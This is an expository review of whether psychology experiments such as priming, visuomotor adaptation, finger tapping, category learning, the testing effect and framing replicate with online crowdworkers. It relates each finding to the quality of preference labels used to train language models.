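All nine effects appeared again in the second session. Zwaan and colleagues had planned to test whether the effects had stayed the same or shrunk by a quarter, but dropped the analysis because the effects were, if anything, larger the second time. Using new materials made no difference. Workers often responded faster in the second session, so they had learned something, but the gap between conditions remained.

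Zwaan and colleagues, using a program called Inquisit, found the reversal with masked arrow primes that Crump and colleagues had missed. *Priming effects in reading words with vertically and horizontally mirrored letters* explains that Inquisit's web version downloads a component to the participant's computer, which makes pictures appear much as they would in a laboratory.

Zwaan and colleagues suggest that these tasks are "so constraining" that they keep the setting and recent experience from affecting behaviour. They point out that every participant did both conditions and that the purpose of the tasks was hard to guess. Earlier research on decision-making experiments, by contrast, had found smaller effects among people who had taken part before.

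The suggestion is plausible, but the study did not test it, since it included no loosely constrained tasks for comparison. Zwaan and colleagues also chose effects they already knew to be robust, so nine successes out of nine does not show how often psychology experiments work online. The false-memory effect, for example, is so dependable that lecturers use it as a classroom demonstration. The Psychonomic Society's *Nine bets on replicability that you will win everywhere* reports an experienced lecturer's advice that it works however bored the students seem.

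### What preference labels have in common with these tasks

The timing problem in masked priming doesn't affect preference labelling. A language model's two answers stay on the screen until the labeller chooses, and a 100 ms delay in recording the click doesn't change which one they chose. The masked priming failure is therefore no reason to distrust preference labels.

The successes depend on features that labelling only partly shares. In most of these tasks, each trial makes clear what the worker has to do, such as typing the colour of a word. In four of the experiments by Crump and colleagues, workers then saw the word "correct" or "incorrect", so anyone who had misread the instructions found out within seconds. A labeller also sees at once that the task is to choose between two answers, but the meaning of "better" is harder to show on a screen than a red square. When there is no agreed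 right answer, nobody can tell the labeller whether each choice was correct. Crump and colleagues' results matched the laboratory's less well in category learning, where the instructions were easier to misunderstand.

The response-time tasks also require quick responses, which leaves little time for distraction. In the cueing task, workers saw a warning whenever they took longer than half a second. Careless workers tend to give wrong answers, which researchers can remove. Crump and colleagues analysed only correct responses in the Stroop task, and Zwaan and colleagues excluded workers who scored below 80 per cent in response-time tasks. A preference label is also a forced choice, but reading two long answers properly can take minutes, and a labeller who skims one still submits a choice that looks like any other. The memory effects also reappeared online without time pressure, so speed can't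 be essential to replication, but it makes inattention easier to detect.

Labelling does resemble these experiments in that the same person judges both items. Some labellers are more generous than others, which would add noise if each scored a single answer out of ten. Asking them to choose between two answers removes most of this noise, much as subtracting one condition from the other removes a computer's lag.

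The experiments also average thousands of responses, 3,840 for Crump and colleagues' Stroop result and about 18,000 for masked priming, whereas a developer often has a single label per item. Workers show the Stroop effect just by trying to name colours, without having to form an opinion, but a labeller has to judge accuracy, tone and length and decide how much each should count.

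## Motor learning experiments

In most of the experiments described so far, a worker pressed a key and the computer recorded which key and when. Motor learning experiments measure how a movement changes over dozens or hundreds of attempts. In a laboratory, researchers often track the hand with a robot arm or a digitising tablet, but online workers use their own trackpads and keyboards.

### Visuomotor rotation

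In a visuomotor rotation experiment, people move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target. After they have practised normally, the software rotates the cursor's path away from the hand's direction. If the rotation is 30° clockwise, a hand movement straight at the target sends the cursor 30° clockwise of it. To hit the target, the person has to move in a direction 30° anticlockwise of it.

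People correct this error in two ways. In deliberate re-aiming, they notice that the cursor is going off course and choose to aim somewhere else. In implicit adaptation, the hand's direction shifts a little after each error without the person intending it or, usually, noticing. Re-aiming can grow with the size of the rotation, but implicit adaptation levels off, typically at 15° to 25°.

Experimenters separate implicit adaptation from re-aiming by hiding the cursor after training and asking people to move straight to the target. Suppose someone was moving 60° away from the target by the end of training, and still misses by 15° when asked to aim directly at it. Implicit adaptation then accounts for roughly 15° of the correction, and re-aiming for the other 45°.

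*Moving outside the lab* (Tsay, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports three such experiments with American workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned $8 an hour. In the first, 100 workers each practised with a rotation of 15°, 30°, 60° or 90°. The instructions explained that the cursor would be rotated and that workers would have to aim away from the target to hit it. By the end of training, the average correction was close to the full rotation in every group. When the cursor disappeared and workers aimed straight at the target, the remaining error was about the same size whether the rotation had been small or large. An earlier laboratory study had found the same pattern.

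Workers learned more slowly than the laboratory participants at first. Tsay and colleagues think this is probably because the people in the laboratory had to report where they were aiming before each reach, which may have helped them find a good strategy. The workers were also older.

The second experiment isolated implicit adaptation. For 80 new workers, the cursor travelled at a fixed angle from the target (0°, 7.5°, 15° or 30°), whichever way they moved. They knew they could not steer it and had been told to ignore it and move straight to the target. At all three non-zero angles, their hands still drifted by about 15° in the direction opposite to the cursor's error. There was no drift at 0°. These results also matched those of an earlier laboratory study.

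In the third experiment, the angle changed at random between movements, and Tsay and colleagues measured how far each error shifted the next movement. The average shift stayed within about 2.5° in either direction. It grew with the size of the error for errors up to about 16°, then levelled off, both for the 60 workers and for 12 people tested in a laboratory.

Implicit adaptation happens whether or not people want it to, so finding it online is weak evidence of how hard workers were trying. The second experiment suggests that most of them understood the instructions, since workers who tried to steer the cursor back to the target would probably have moved much more than 15° away from it. But Tsay and colleagues had asked workers what they were supposed to do and ended the session for anyone who answered incorrectly.

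### Similar averages, noisier movements

Individual workers moved less consistently than laboratory participants. The standard deviation of a person's movement direction was 19.0° online and 12.4° in the laboratory in the first experiment, and 8.2° and 4.5° in the second. The third experiment also showed more variation online.

This extra noise largely cancels in a group average, but it makes each worker's own average less precise. If a person's movements vary independently, a worker would have to make about 2.3 times as many movements as a laboratory participant in the first experiment, and 3.3 times as many in the second, for their averages to be equally precise.

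These figures describe workers who had passed several checks. The software ended the session if a worker missed an attention check, or if the standard deviation of their movement direction exceeded 10° before the rotation began. Tsay and colleagues also replaced 11 people who had too many outlying movements. An unscreened group would probably have been even noisier.

It is also unclear how much of the noise came from working at home. The pandemic had stopped laboratory research, so Tsay and colleagues compared their workers with participants from earlier studies. Those participants had mostly moved a whole arm, with the hand hidden from view, while most workers moved a finger or wrist on a trackpad they could see. The groups also differed in age and some details of the procedure.

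Weightman, Brittain and colleagues (2022), in *Residual errors in visuomotor adaptation persist despite extended motor preparation periods*, investigated why people usually stop a few degrees short of fully correcting a rotation. An earlier laboratory study had found that people corrected a 45° rotation completely if they had to wait 2.5 seconds before moving, which gave them time to plan. Weightman and colleagues tested this online with nine groups of 20 people, using three rotations and three waiting times. All nine groups fell short of full correction, including the one with the same rotation and waiting time as the earlier study.

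Poor control over people at home could have explained this failure, so Weightman and colleagues repeated that condition with 20 people in a laboratory, using the same instructions and task. The laboratory group corrected 87.2 per cent of the rotation and the online group 86.1 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly before training, at the end of it or afterwards. The failure also occurred in the laboratory, but with only online data it would have been easy to blame online testing.

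Weightman and colleagues also found no significant difference in variance. This is consistent with the extra noise among Tsay and colleagues' workers, because Weightman and colleagues compared how much people differed from one another, not how much each person's movements varied. In Tsay and colleagues' second experiment, the spread between people was similar in the two settings even though each worker's movements were noisier. Weightman and colleagues also had only 20 people in each group, so one variance would have to be about 2.5 times the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

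The online participants in this study were also not crowdworkers. Weightman and colleagues recruited them through posters, adverts and personal contact, and they took part for course credit or for nothing. Their average age was about 22, and they could contact a researcher if they didn't understand the task. The close match shows that people can do this task well at home, but it doesn't show how careful paid crowdworkers would be.

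Researchers who use crowdworkers often deal with noisy data by recruiting more participants. For one experiment in *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects*, the researchers calculated from laboratory data that they needed at least nine people. They recruited 48 on Prolific because pilot work had suggested that online data would be more variable and that people would adapt less. *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* used 415 Prolific participants, about ten times as many as comparable laboratory studies.

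Large samples can also reveal trends that small ones miss. Kish's *Citizen Scientists Contribute to Motor Learning Research* describes a later project by Tsay and others that collected more than 2,000 sessions from volunteers at home. Each took about eight minutes, compared with about 80 for a typical laboratory experiment. Earlier laboratory studies had produced conflicting results on the effect of age, perhaps because they were small and concentrated on the very young and the very old. In the larger dataset, adaptation peaked between the ages of 35 and 45. But the researchers could predict only about 15 per cent of the variance in the data, and the lack of supervision and differences in people's equipment added noise.

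### Finger tapping

Typing a short sequence of keys needs even less equipment. In the standard finger-tapping task, right-handed people use their left hand to type 4-1-3-2-4, pressing 1 with the little finger and 4 with the index finger. They type the sequence as many times as they can in ten seconds, rest for ten seconds, then repeat. Researchers measure speed in keypresses per second, counting only correctly typed sequences.

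People learning a motor skill improve quickly in the first few minutes, and much of the improvement seems to happen while they are resting. For example, someone might type both the first and last correct sequences of a practice period at 2.0 keypresses per second, then start the next period at 2.4 after a rest. The change during practice, called the micro-online gain, is zero, and the change across the rest, called the micro-offline gain, is 0.4 keypresses per second.

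*Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds* (Bönstrup, Iturrate and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these jumps would appear on Mechanical Turk. Workers earned $2 for a 12-minute session with 36 practice periods. Of the 499 who finished, 389 (78 per cent) had followed the instructions. The table compares these 389 with 27 people who had done the task in a laboratory. The gains are totals over the first five practice periods and the four rests between them.

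| Keypresses per second | Workers | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the first practice period | 1.93 | 1.17 |
| Gain during practice | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Gain across rests | 1.24 | 1.68 |
| Total early gain | 1.31 | 1.87 |
| Speed from the 11th practice period onwards | 3.80 | 3.67 |

In both groups, almost all of the early improvement appeared across the rests. The workers' gain across rests was smaller than the laboratory group's, but not significantly. Their total early gain was significantly smaller, probably because they started faster and ended at about the same speed. Bönstrup and colleagues suggest that the workers may have had more typing experience.

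Individuals varied widely around these averages. The published standard errors imply that the total gain across the four rests had a standard deviation of about 2.4 keypresses per second among workers and 1.7 in the laboratory. If the gains follow a normal distribution, about 30 per cent of workers would have lost speed over the rests in total, compared with 16 per cent of laboratory participants. Some of this spread reflects real differences between people, and some is noise. Although individual workers' data were noisier, Bönstrup and colleagues found that a sample of more than 100 workers gave a more precise average than their laboratory group. A sample of workers the size of a typical laboratory study gave more variable results.

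The exclusions may also have made the two groups look more alike. Bönstrup and colleagues removed workers who used the wrong hand, kept typing the wrong keys or hardly typed. They also removed anyone whose speed dropped by more than 20 per cent after an initial improvement, which they took as a sign of reduced effort. This is a reasonable way to find people who gave up, but it selects workers partly by their change in speed, which the experiment was meant to measure.

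### Do people learn while they rest?

Bönstrup and colleagues interpret the jumps as a rapid form of memory consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes stable. On this view, most of the learning happens during the rests between ten-second practice periods. But someone who learned only during practice could produce the same jumps. Suppose ten seconds of practice improve a person's skill by 0.4 keypresses per second, while fatigue slows them by the same amount. Their speed stays flat during practice. The fatigue wears off during the rest, so they start the next period 0.4 faster, and all of the learning is wrongly attributed to the rest.

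Bönstrup and colleagues tried to rule this out with more workers. If the jumps came from recovery, shorter practice periods should have made them smaller, because people would have less time to tire. But the gain across rests was 1.89 keypresses per second for workers who practised for five seconds at a time, compared with 1.48 for similarly fast workers who practised for ten. Varying the length of practice unpredictably, so that people couldn't slow down as the end approached, made little difference to the gain.

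These results count against fatigue as the main cause, but they don't rule out planning. However long people have just been practising, they can use a rest to plan their next few keypresses, which makes the first sequence faster.

Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition*, tested more directly whether people learn during short breaks. If they do, they should end up more skilled than people who practise for the same time without breaks. One group practised for three ten-second periods, with a ten-second rest before each, and the other practised for 30 seconds without stopping. Everyone then saw a three-second countdown and took a 20-second test. After a five-minute break and another test, they repeated the procedure.

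Das and colleagues ran this experiment in a laboratory and on Prolific, analysing data from 85 people in the laboratory and 358 online. The groups with breaks showed micro-offline gains in both settings. The effect size, here the average gain divided by the standard deviation of people's gains, was d = 0.59 in the laboratory and 0.26 online. The online figure could be lower because the average gain was smaller or because people's gains varied more. An experimenter would need about five times as many people to detect the online effect with the same statistical power.

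During training, the people who took breaks also typed more correct keys than those who did not, but this advantage had disappeared by the first test. That test began after a three-second countdown, which gave the people without breaks very little time to catch up by learning at rest. In both settings, the two groups performed about equally well on all five tests.

Das and colleagues designed the online experiment to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.3, so it could have missed a small lasting benefit. But if nearly all early learning came from the rests, as the consolidation account claims, removing them should have left people far behind.

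Das and colleagues also asked visitors to a public science event in Germany to type sequences that never repeated. These visitors could not learn a particular sequence, but their speed jumped after a rest about as much as it did for people who typed the same sequence throughout. The group with changing sequences had smaller jumps when the screen no longer showed the next sequence during the rest. In a separate experiment with 35 people, the jumps were smaller but did not disappear when participants could see only one upcoming key at a time instead of five. Das and colleagues conclude that planning causes part of the gain, and that recovery from fatigue or similar slowing probably contributes too.

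Researchers from the group behind the 2020 experiments still interpret the gains as learning. Dash, Iwane and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence action representations contextualize during early skill learning*, recorded brain activity in 26 people while they did the task. To check whether planning could explain the gains, they left out the first three keypresses of each practice period, and the gains hardly changed. They also found that as people learned, the brain activity patterns for the index finger's two presses in 4-1-3-2-4, the first and the last, became more distinct, mainly across the rests. People whose patterns changed more across the rests also had larger micro-offline gains (a correlation of 0.90).

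In *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning*, Kistler, Fakhreddine and colleagues (2026) filmed the fingers of 20 people with a high-speed camera. With practice, separate keypresses merged into overlapping movements of several fingers. This coordination changed more across rests than during practice, and the changes across rests predicted how much people learned. They found no sign that fatigue broke up the new movements late in training. They also cite an experiment in which disturbing monkeys' brain activity during rests greatly reduced the gains, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

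Dash and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about early learning from sequences that never repeat, or from experiments with too little practice. Their first point is fair, because two groups can show jumps of the same size for different reasons. The visitors' results therefore don't prove that people who repeat a sequence learn nothing at rest. The point about practice is less persuasive against the comparison of training with and without breaks, because Das and colleagues' participants typed for 160 seconds, including the tests, and the people in Dash and colleagues' experiment had reached 95 per cent of their best performance after about 110 seconds.

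Neither Dash and colleagues nor Kistler and colleagues included a group that trained without breaks. Both compared the end of one practice period with the start of the next, so their measurements could still include some recovery or planning. On the current evidence, the jump in speed after a break is a poor measure of learning, because taking breaks did not leave people more skilled. The brain may well process a movement during a short rest, though, as the monkey experiment suggests.

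The jump appears in laboratories, on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, so the argument over what it means has little to do with where people did the task. Because both accounts predict the jump, repeating the original experiment with more workers would not show which is right. Das and colleagues made progress by adding conditions in which the two accounts predicted different results.

A similar problem can arise with preference labels. If labellers on two platforms both tend to choose the more confident of two answers, the tendency is probably real, but finding it twice does not show whether they chose those answers because they were more accurate or because they sounded more certain. To find out, a developer would have to vary confidence and accuracy separately.

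### What still needs a laboratory

Some motor experiments require equipment that workers do not have. In a force-field experiment, people hold a robot's handle, which pushes their hand off course as they reach, and they learn to push back. An online experiment can show a false cursor position, but a trackpad cannot push the hand. Other experiments use a device that vibrates the tendons to disturb people's sense of where their limbs are. Tsay and colleagues suggest keeping such work in the laboratory, or sending equipment such as virtual reality headsets to participants' homes.

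A constant lag cancels out when experimenters compare response times, but in a rotation experiment, a delay between the movement and the cursor can change how much people learn. In *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation*, Jang, Shadmehr and Albert (2023) tested people at home and waited one second after each movement ended before showing them where the cursor had gone. This delay reduced implicit adaptation by almost 90 per cent, and six of the 21 participants did not adapt at all.

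Ordinary computers have much shorter delays than that, and Jang and colleagues reproduced several laboratory findings with people at home when the cursor moved normally. For example, people adapted faster when they met the same rotation a second time, and more slowly when the second rotation went the other way. Tsay and colleagues still advise caution in using online data to estimate the absolute amount of adaptation, because delays are longer and more variable online than in a laboratory. Comparisons between conditions are safer if people use similar equipment in each.

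Other absolute measurements depend on the equipment. Tsay and colleagues did not record the size of workers' screens or the sensitivity of their trackpads, so they could not say exactly how far each hand had moved. In *A novel video game for remote studies of motor adaptation in children*, children adapted similarly with a mouse at home and a tablet in a laboratory. But the software took an average of 167 ms to register the initial direction of a movement at home and 96 ms in the laboratory. The researchers had expected timing to depend on each family's computer and internet connection, so they measured direction once the cursor had travelled a set distance, rather than after a set time.

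## Tasks that depend on understanding instructions and sustained effort

Some experiments have longer instructions than the reaction-time tasks, and participants have to remember what happened on earlier trials and keep trying when they make little progress. Crump and colleagues ran three such experiments on Mechanical Turk, all using the same category-learning task.

### Learning to sort eight objects

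The task comes from a 1961 study by the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. People see eight objects one at a time, put each in category A or B, and find out after each choice whether they were right. The objects differ in three features. For example, each might be blue or purple, smooth or rough, and striped or plain. The original study used six kinds of rule to divide them, including these four:

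- **Type I** depends on one feature. Blue objects belong in A and purple ones in B.
- **Type II** depends on two features together. Objects belong in A if they are blue and smooth, or purple and rough. Knowing only the colour or only the texture doesn't help.
- **Type IV** depends on overall similarity. Objects belong in A if they have at least two of three features, such as blue, smooth and striped.
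- **Type VI** depends on all three features, and changing any one of them moves an object to the other category. The best approach may be to memorise all eight objects.

In laboratories, people usually learn Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III to V at similar speeds, and Type VI slowest. Theories of how people form concepts have to explain this order.

In the first experiment by Crump and colleagues, 228 workers each learned one of the six problems, for $1 and a one-in-ten chance of winning another $10. They worked in blocks of 16 trials until they had completed two perfect blocks in a row or reached the limit of 15 blocks. Crump and colleagues compared the results with those of a 1994 laboratory study that used almost the same procedure.

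Workers learned Type I about as quickly as the laboratory participants, with error rates below 10 per cent by the second block. But on almost every problem they took nearly twice as many blocks as the laboratory participants to complete two blocks without an error, and on the harder problems their error rate levelled off near 20 per cent. In the laboratory, errors had fallen below 10 per cent by block 15 on every problem except Type VI. The usual advantage of Type II over Types III to V was also hard to see among the workers.

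Crump and colleagues found that many workers never mastered their problem, which explains most of the gap. An average error rate of 20 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a typical worker got one object in five wrong. The average would be the same if 60 per cent of workers had mastered a problem and the other 40 per cent were guessing, though the real split was probably less extreme. Almost nobody seemed to respond at random, so the workers who never mastered their problem were not clicking carelessly.

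### Higher pay and comprehension questions

One possible explanation was that the workers needed a better reason to try. In the second experiment, Crump and colleagues paid 41 workers 75 cents with no bonus, and another 41 $2 with a bonus of up to $2.50. The bonus depended on ten trials chosen at random, and every trial after a worker had mastered the problem counted as correct, so learning faster raised the expected bonus. About half of each group worked on a Type II problem and the rest on a Type IV problem.

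Crump and colleagues recruited 40 workers in two hours at the higher rate, but needed about two days at the lower one. Higher pay also reduced the share of workers who quit partway from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent. But error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, or between them and the workers in the first experiment. A rule of thumb is that detecting an effect of d standard deviations reliably takes 16/d² people per group. With about 20 workers per problem at each new pay level, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so higher pay could still have reduced errors modestly.

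Workers' comments after the first experiment suggested another explanation, which is that some had believed the rule changed from one block to the next. That would fit the results, because these workers could relearn a Type I rule within a few trials but would keep abandoning their progress on a harder one.

For the third experiment, Crump and colleagues added questions at the end of the instructions, such as whether the rule would change and whether it was possible to get every answer right. Workers who got any question wrong had to reread the instructions and try again until they got them all right. The 200 workers received the same pay as those in the first experiment and learned a problem of Type I, II, IV or VI.

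The results were now much closer to the laboratory's, especially for Types I and IV. All the workers given a Type I problem mastered it, as did 73 per cent of those given Type II, 56 per cent given Type IV and 45 per cent given Type VI. Type VI was still harder for workers than for laboratory participants. Type II was also harder than in the 1994 study, but a later laboratory study had also found that people learned Types II and IV at about the same rate.

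The improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the questions, because Crump and colleagues also replaced the coloured squares with the simpler shapes from the 1994 study. Their pilot data suggested that the shapes were not the main factor, but they did not randomly assign workers to answer the questions or skip them. It seems unlikely that the questions drove confused workers away instead of correcting them, since the share of people who started but were not in the final data fell from about 21 per cent in the first experiment to 14 per cent in the third.

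### Clearer rules or a bonus

Crump and colleagues concluded that checking comprehension had improved their data considerably more than raising pay, but they were comparing separate experiments. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) varied instructions and pay within a single experiment, using a task much closer to labelling data for AI. They asked 307 people on Prolific to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a person in a wheelchair.

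Some participants had detailed rules: no steps, no doorstep higher than two centimetres, and a handrail on every ramp. Others had incomplete rules that left out the height limit and the handrail. A third group had only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

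| Condition | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus | 80.1% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |

The detailed rules raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points over the general standard. The bonus made people spend 27 per cent longer on each image, so they were probably trying harder, but it raised accuracy by only two points.

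However, one of the researchers had decided which labels were correct by applying the detailed rules. A participant given the general standard who accepted a ramp without a handrail was therefore marked wrong, even if a wheelchair user could have got in. So the 11 points show that people's labels come closer to a researcher's definition if the researcher tells them what it is, not that the other participants were careless or confused.

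Other evidence on pay mostly agrees with what Crump and colleagues found in 2012. Keith, Tay and Harms (2017), in *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, list several MTurk studies in which financial incentives did not make workers more accurate. An important exception is a 2015 experiment, described in *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), in which Ho and others found that higher pay could improve quality on tasks where extra effort produces better answers. Extra effort makes little difference on many easy tasks, because people already do them about as well as they can.

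Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, tested higher pay rates than most earlier studies. They offered people on Prolific either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for two short learning games and a survey. About 23 per cent of the better-paid participants dropped out, compared with 36 to 44 per cent of the others, so higher pay seems to reliably reduce dropout.

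Ritchey and colleagues also report that better-paid participants were more accurate, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between pay and points scored was only 0.16, and it disappeared within the individual groups. The researchers calculated hourly pay from the time each person took, so it partly measures speed. More of the low-paid participants had also dropped out, which may have changed who was left to compare.

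The 2012 result therefore holds up well for dropout and fairly well for accuracy, but it does not show that pay never matters. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation methods, concludes that bonuses can improve accuracy, depending on the task's difficulty and the clarity of the criteria. The experiment on building entrances fits that conclusion, since the bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the detailed rules, but Laux and colleagues do not report whether the effect was significantly larger in that group than in the others.

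### The testing effect

Understanding the instructions may not be enough if a task requires steady concentration. In the testing effect, people remember material better after practising recall than after studying it again. The average benefit in meta-analyses is between 0.50 and 0.88 standard deviations.

Sigayret, Parmentier and Silvestre (2026), in *Testing the testing effect on prolific*, did not find the testing effect in either of two experiments. In the first, undergraduates read two texts of about 500 words, one on ancient Rome and one on expressionist art. After one text, they answered ten multiple-choice questions about key terms and saw the correct answers. After the other, they reread the terms and definitions. Ten weeks later, the 67 who returned and passed the checks took a test on both texts. They averaged 9.8 out of 20 on the text they had been quizzed on and 9.6 on the other.

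In the second experiment, people watched a video of about two and a half minutes on how lightning forms. They then either watched it again or wrote down everything they could remember. Two days later, the 129 people who completed the experiment tried to recall the video's 19 key ideas. Those who had written down what they remembered recalled an average of 7.4 ideas, compared with 6.5 for those who had rewatched the video, a difference that was not statistically significant.

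Sigayret and colleagues think the participants probably did not engage deeply enough for practice to help. In the first experiment, people spent an average of 14 minutes on a session that should have taken 25. Before the second, the researchers asked 426 people to spend at least three minutes summarising a text, and only 240 did. They invited only those 240 to continue, so the other 186 people's lack of effort can't explain the result. Leaving out participants with unusually short or long completion times did not change the result.

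The two experiments also had features that could have hidden the effect among people who were trying hard. A single practice session may have had little remaining effect after ten weeks. Only 67 of the 169 people who signed up for the first experiment provided final data. In the second, everyone read a list of all 19 ideas after the practice, which gave the group that had not practised a chance to catch up. The second result is also imprecise. The difference was about 0.18 standard deviations, but if the groups were roughly equal in size, the data are compatible with a true benefit of up to about 0.5.

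The material may have been a problem too. Sigayret and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which retrieval practice did not help undergraduates learn from a long and difficult academic text either. When Weightman and colleagues' rotation experiment failed online, they tested a supervised group. Sigayret and colleagues did not do this with their own materials, so it is hard to attribute their result to Prolific.

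Other researchers have found the testing effect online with simpler material. In *The role of variable retrieval in effective learning*, Butowska-Buczyńska, Kliś and colleagues (2024) taught Finnish words to 69 Polish speakers on Prolific. A day later, participants remembered 60 per cent of the words they had practised recalling and 49 per cent of those they had restudied.

In *The testing effect for mediator final test cues*, Coppens, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2016) found the effect on MTurk with word pairs such as "mother – child". Workers learned 16 pairs by recalling or restudying them, answered trivia questions for half an hour, and then tried to recall the second word of each pair from a new cue, such as "father". Retrieval practice led to higher recall than restudying did, by 15 percentage points across four online samples and 13 points across five laboratory experiments. Scores tended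 to vary more online, even though Coppens and colleagues had excluded the roughly one in six workers who did not clearly say they had been free of distraction.

These workers earned about $1.50 for a 45-minute session, so neither a long task nor low pay rules out a testing effect. One difference that may matter is how much effort the task enforces. A worker learning word pairs has to type an answer on every practice trial, but someone reading a 500-word text can skim it. The experiments also differed in their delays and materials, so this is only a plausible explanation.

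Crowdworkers can also stay engaged with a hard problem. Wang, Chen and Wieman (2024), in *Can Crowdsourcing Platforms Be Useful for Educational Research?*, asked people to work out the weight of a gift by balancing it against bricks on a simulated seesaw. They compared 36 science and engineering undergraduates from Prolific with 325 students on a university physics course. In each group, 42 per cent solved the final problem, although the course had covered the relevant physics a few weeks earlier and many of the Prolific participants did not know the formula. Among those who failed, Prolific participants spent a median of 4.3 minutes on the problem and physics students spent 1.1 minutes.

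The Prolific sample was small, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 58 per cent. The two groups also had different incentives. Prolific participants earned $4, plus $2 for a correct answer, while the physics students received 90 per cent of their course credit even if they were wrong, and took part while preparing for exams. The students also worked unsupervised, so the study doesn't compare crowdworkers with people in a laboratory. But it counts against the idea that crowdworkers as a group avoid mental effort.

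### What labelling guidelines ask for

Preference labelling also requires both understanding and effort. Under OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues published with their paper, labellers had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these criteria conflicted, they were to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but usually truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even in those evaluations, they could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were not high.

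OpenAI screened applicants partly by asking them to rank answers and flag sensitive content, then comparing their decisions with its researchers' own. This is more demanding than the questions Crump and colleagues used. A quiz can show that a labeller knows truthfulness comes first, but not that they will notice a false statement in the fourth paragraph of an answer. A screening test can measure whether they notice such errors, but only on the test's items and when applicants know they are being assessed.

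None of the experiments above asked workers to choose between a language model's answers, so applying their results to labelling is an inference. The category-learning results still give some reason for concern, because some workers misunderstood a basic point about the task even though they got feedback after every choice. Labellers usually don't get such feedback, so one who misread a guideline could apply the wrong priority to hundreds of comparisons.

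The experiment on building entrances suggests that developers could get more consistent labels by replacing general standards such as "helpful" with detailed rules. But rules for a good answer are harder to write than rules for a ramp, and detailed rules change what the labels measure. If the guidelines say that the shorter of two accurate answers is always better, a labeller's choice shows how well they followed the guidelines, not which answer they preferred. Such labels are useful for enforcing a policy, but not for finding out what people like.

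*Counting on Consensus* warns that flat payments can reward speed over accuracy. Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison. A labeller who skims both answers in two minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who spends five minutes checking them earns $6. Hourly pay removes this incentive. Accuracy bonuses are another option, since effort probably matters when comparing two long answers, but the company would need to know which answer was better. If it rewarded agreement with other labellers instead, people could earn more by guessing the majority's choice.

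## Framing, anchoring and other judgement effects

Labellers make judgements and choices, and psychologists have studied for decades how the wording of a question changes both. These experiments are closer to labelling than the Stroop task or finger tapping, because participants give an opinion or an estimate and usually aren't told whether it was right.

### The disease problem and anchoring

A framing effect occurs when describing the same options in different words changes which one people choose. In the best-known example, published by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, participants imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes to fight it. One group reads that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die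 under Programme A, while Programme B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

The two descriptions are equivalent, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Programme B would also save 200 people on average. But people tend to choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move towards a number people have just seen, even if that number is little help. Suppose one group learns that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high, and another that it is less than 45,000 feet. Both statements are true, but the second group will typically give higher estimates of the mountain's height.

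### Laboratory and online samples in the Many Labs projects

In the Many Labs projects, dozens of research teams ran the same experiments on different groups of people. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), which reports the first project, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Twenty-seven samples were tested in laboratories and nine online, including one of 1,000 MTurk workers. The table shows six of the effects, with the share of samples in which each was statistically significant in the expected direction.

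| Finding | Original d | Many Labs d | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates move towards an anchor (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% of samples |
| More people refuse to "allow" speeches against democracy than agree to "forbid" them | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| People prefer a sure gain, but gamble to avoid a loss (the disease problem) | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| People report watching more television if the answer options run higher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
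| People agree more with a quotation if it comes from someone they like | – | 0.32 | 47% |
| A faint picture of banknotes makes people more supportive of the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

If the two disease programmes were equally popular overall, a d of 0.60 means about 64 per cent of people chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 36 per cent when they read about deaths. On the same assumption, the original study's figures would be about 75 and 25 per cent. The quotation effect was significant in a low share of samples partly because many samples were small. Detecting an effect of 0.3 reliably takes almost 180 people per group, and many samples had about 100 people in total.

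Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, one was very weak, and two did not appear. The framing effect was about as large online as in the laboratory. Anchoring differed slightly between the two settings on all four questions, and Klein and colleagues suggest that this may be because some samples knew more about topics such as the height of Everest. Overall, effect sizes varied far more between effects than between samples or settings.

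The laboratory and online conditions differed less than this comparison suggests, because people in the laboratories used the same website as everyone else and experimenters interacted with them only if they had a question. The project shows that these effects do not need a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about crowdworkers in particular, because only about 30 per cent of the online participants were MTurk workers.

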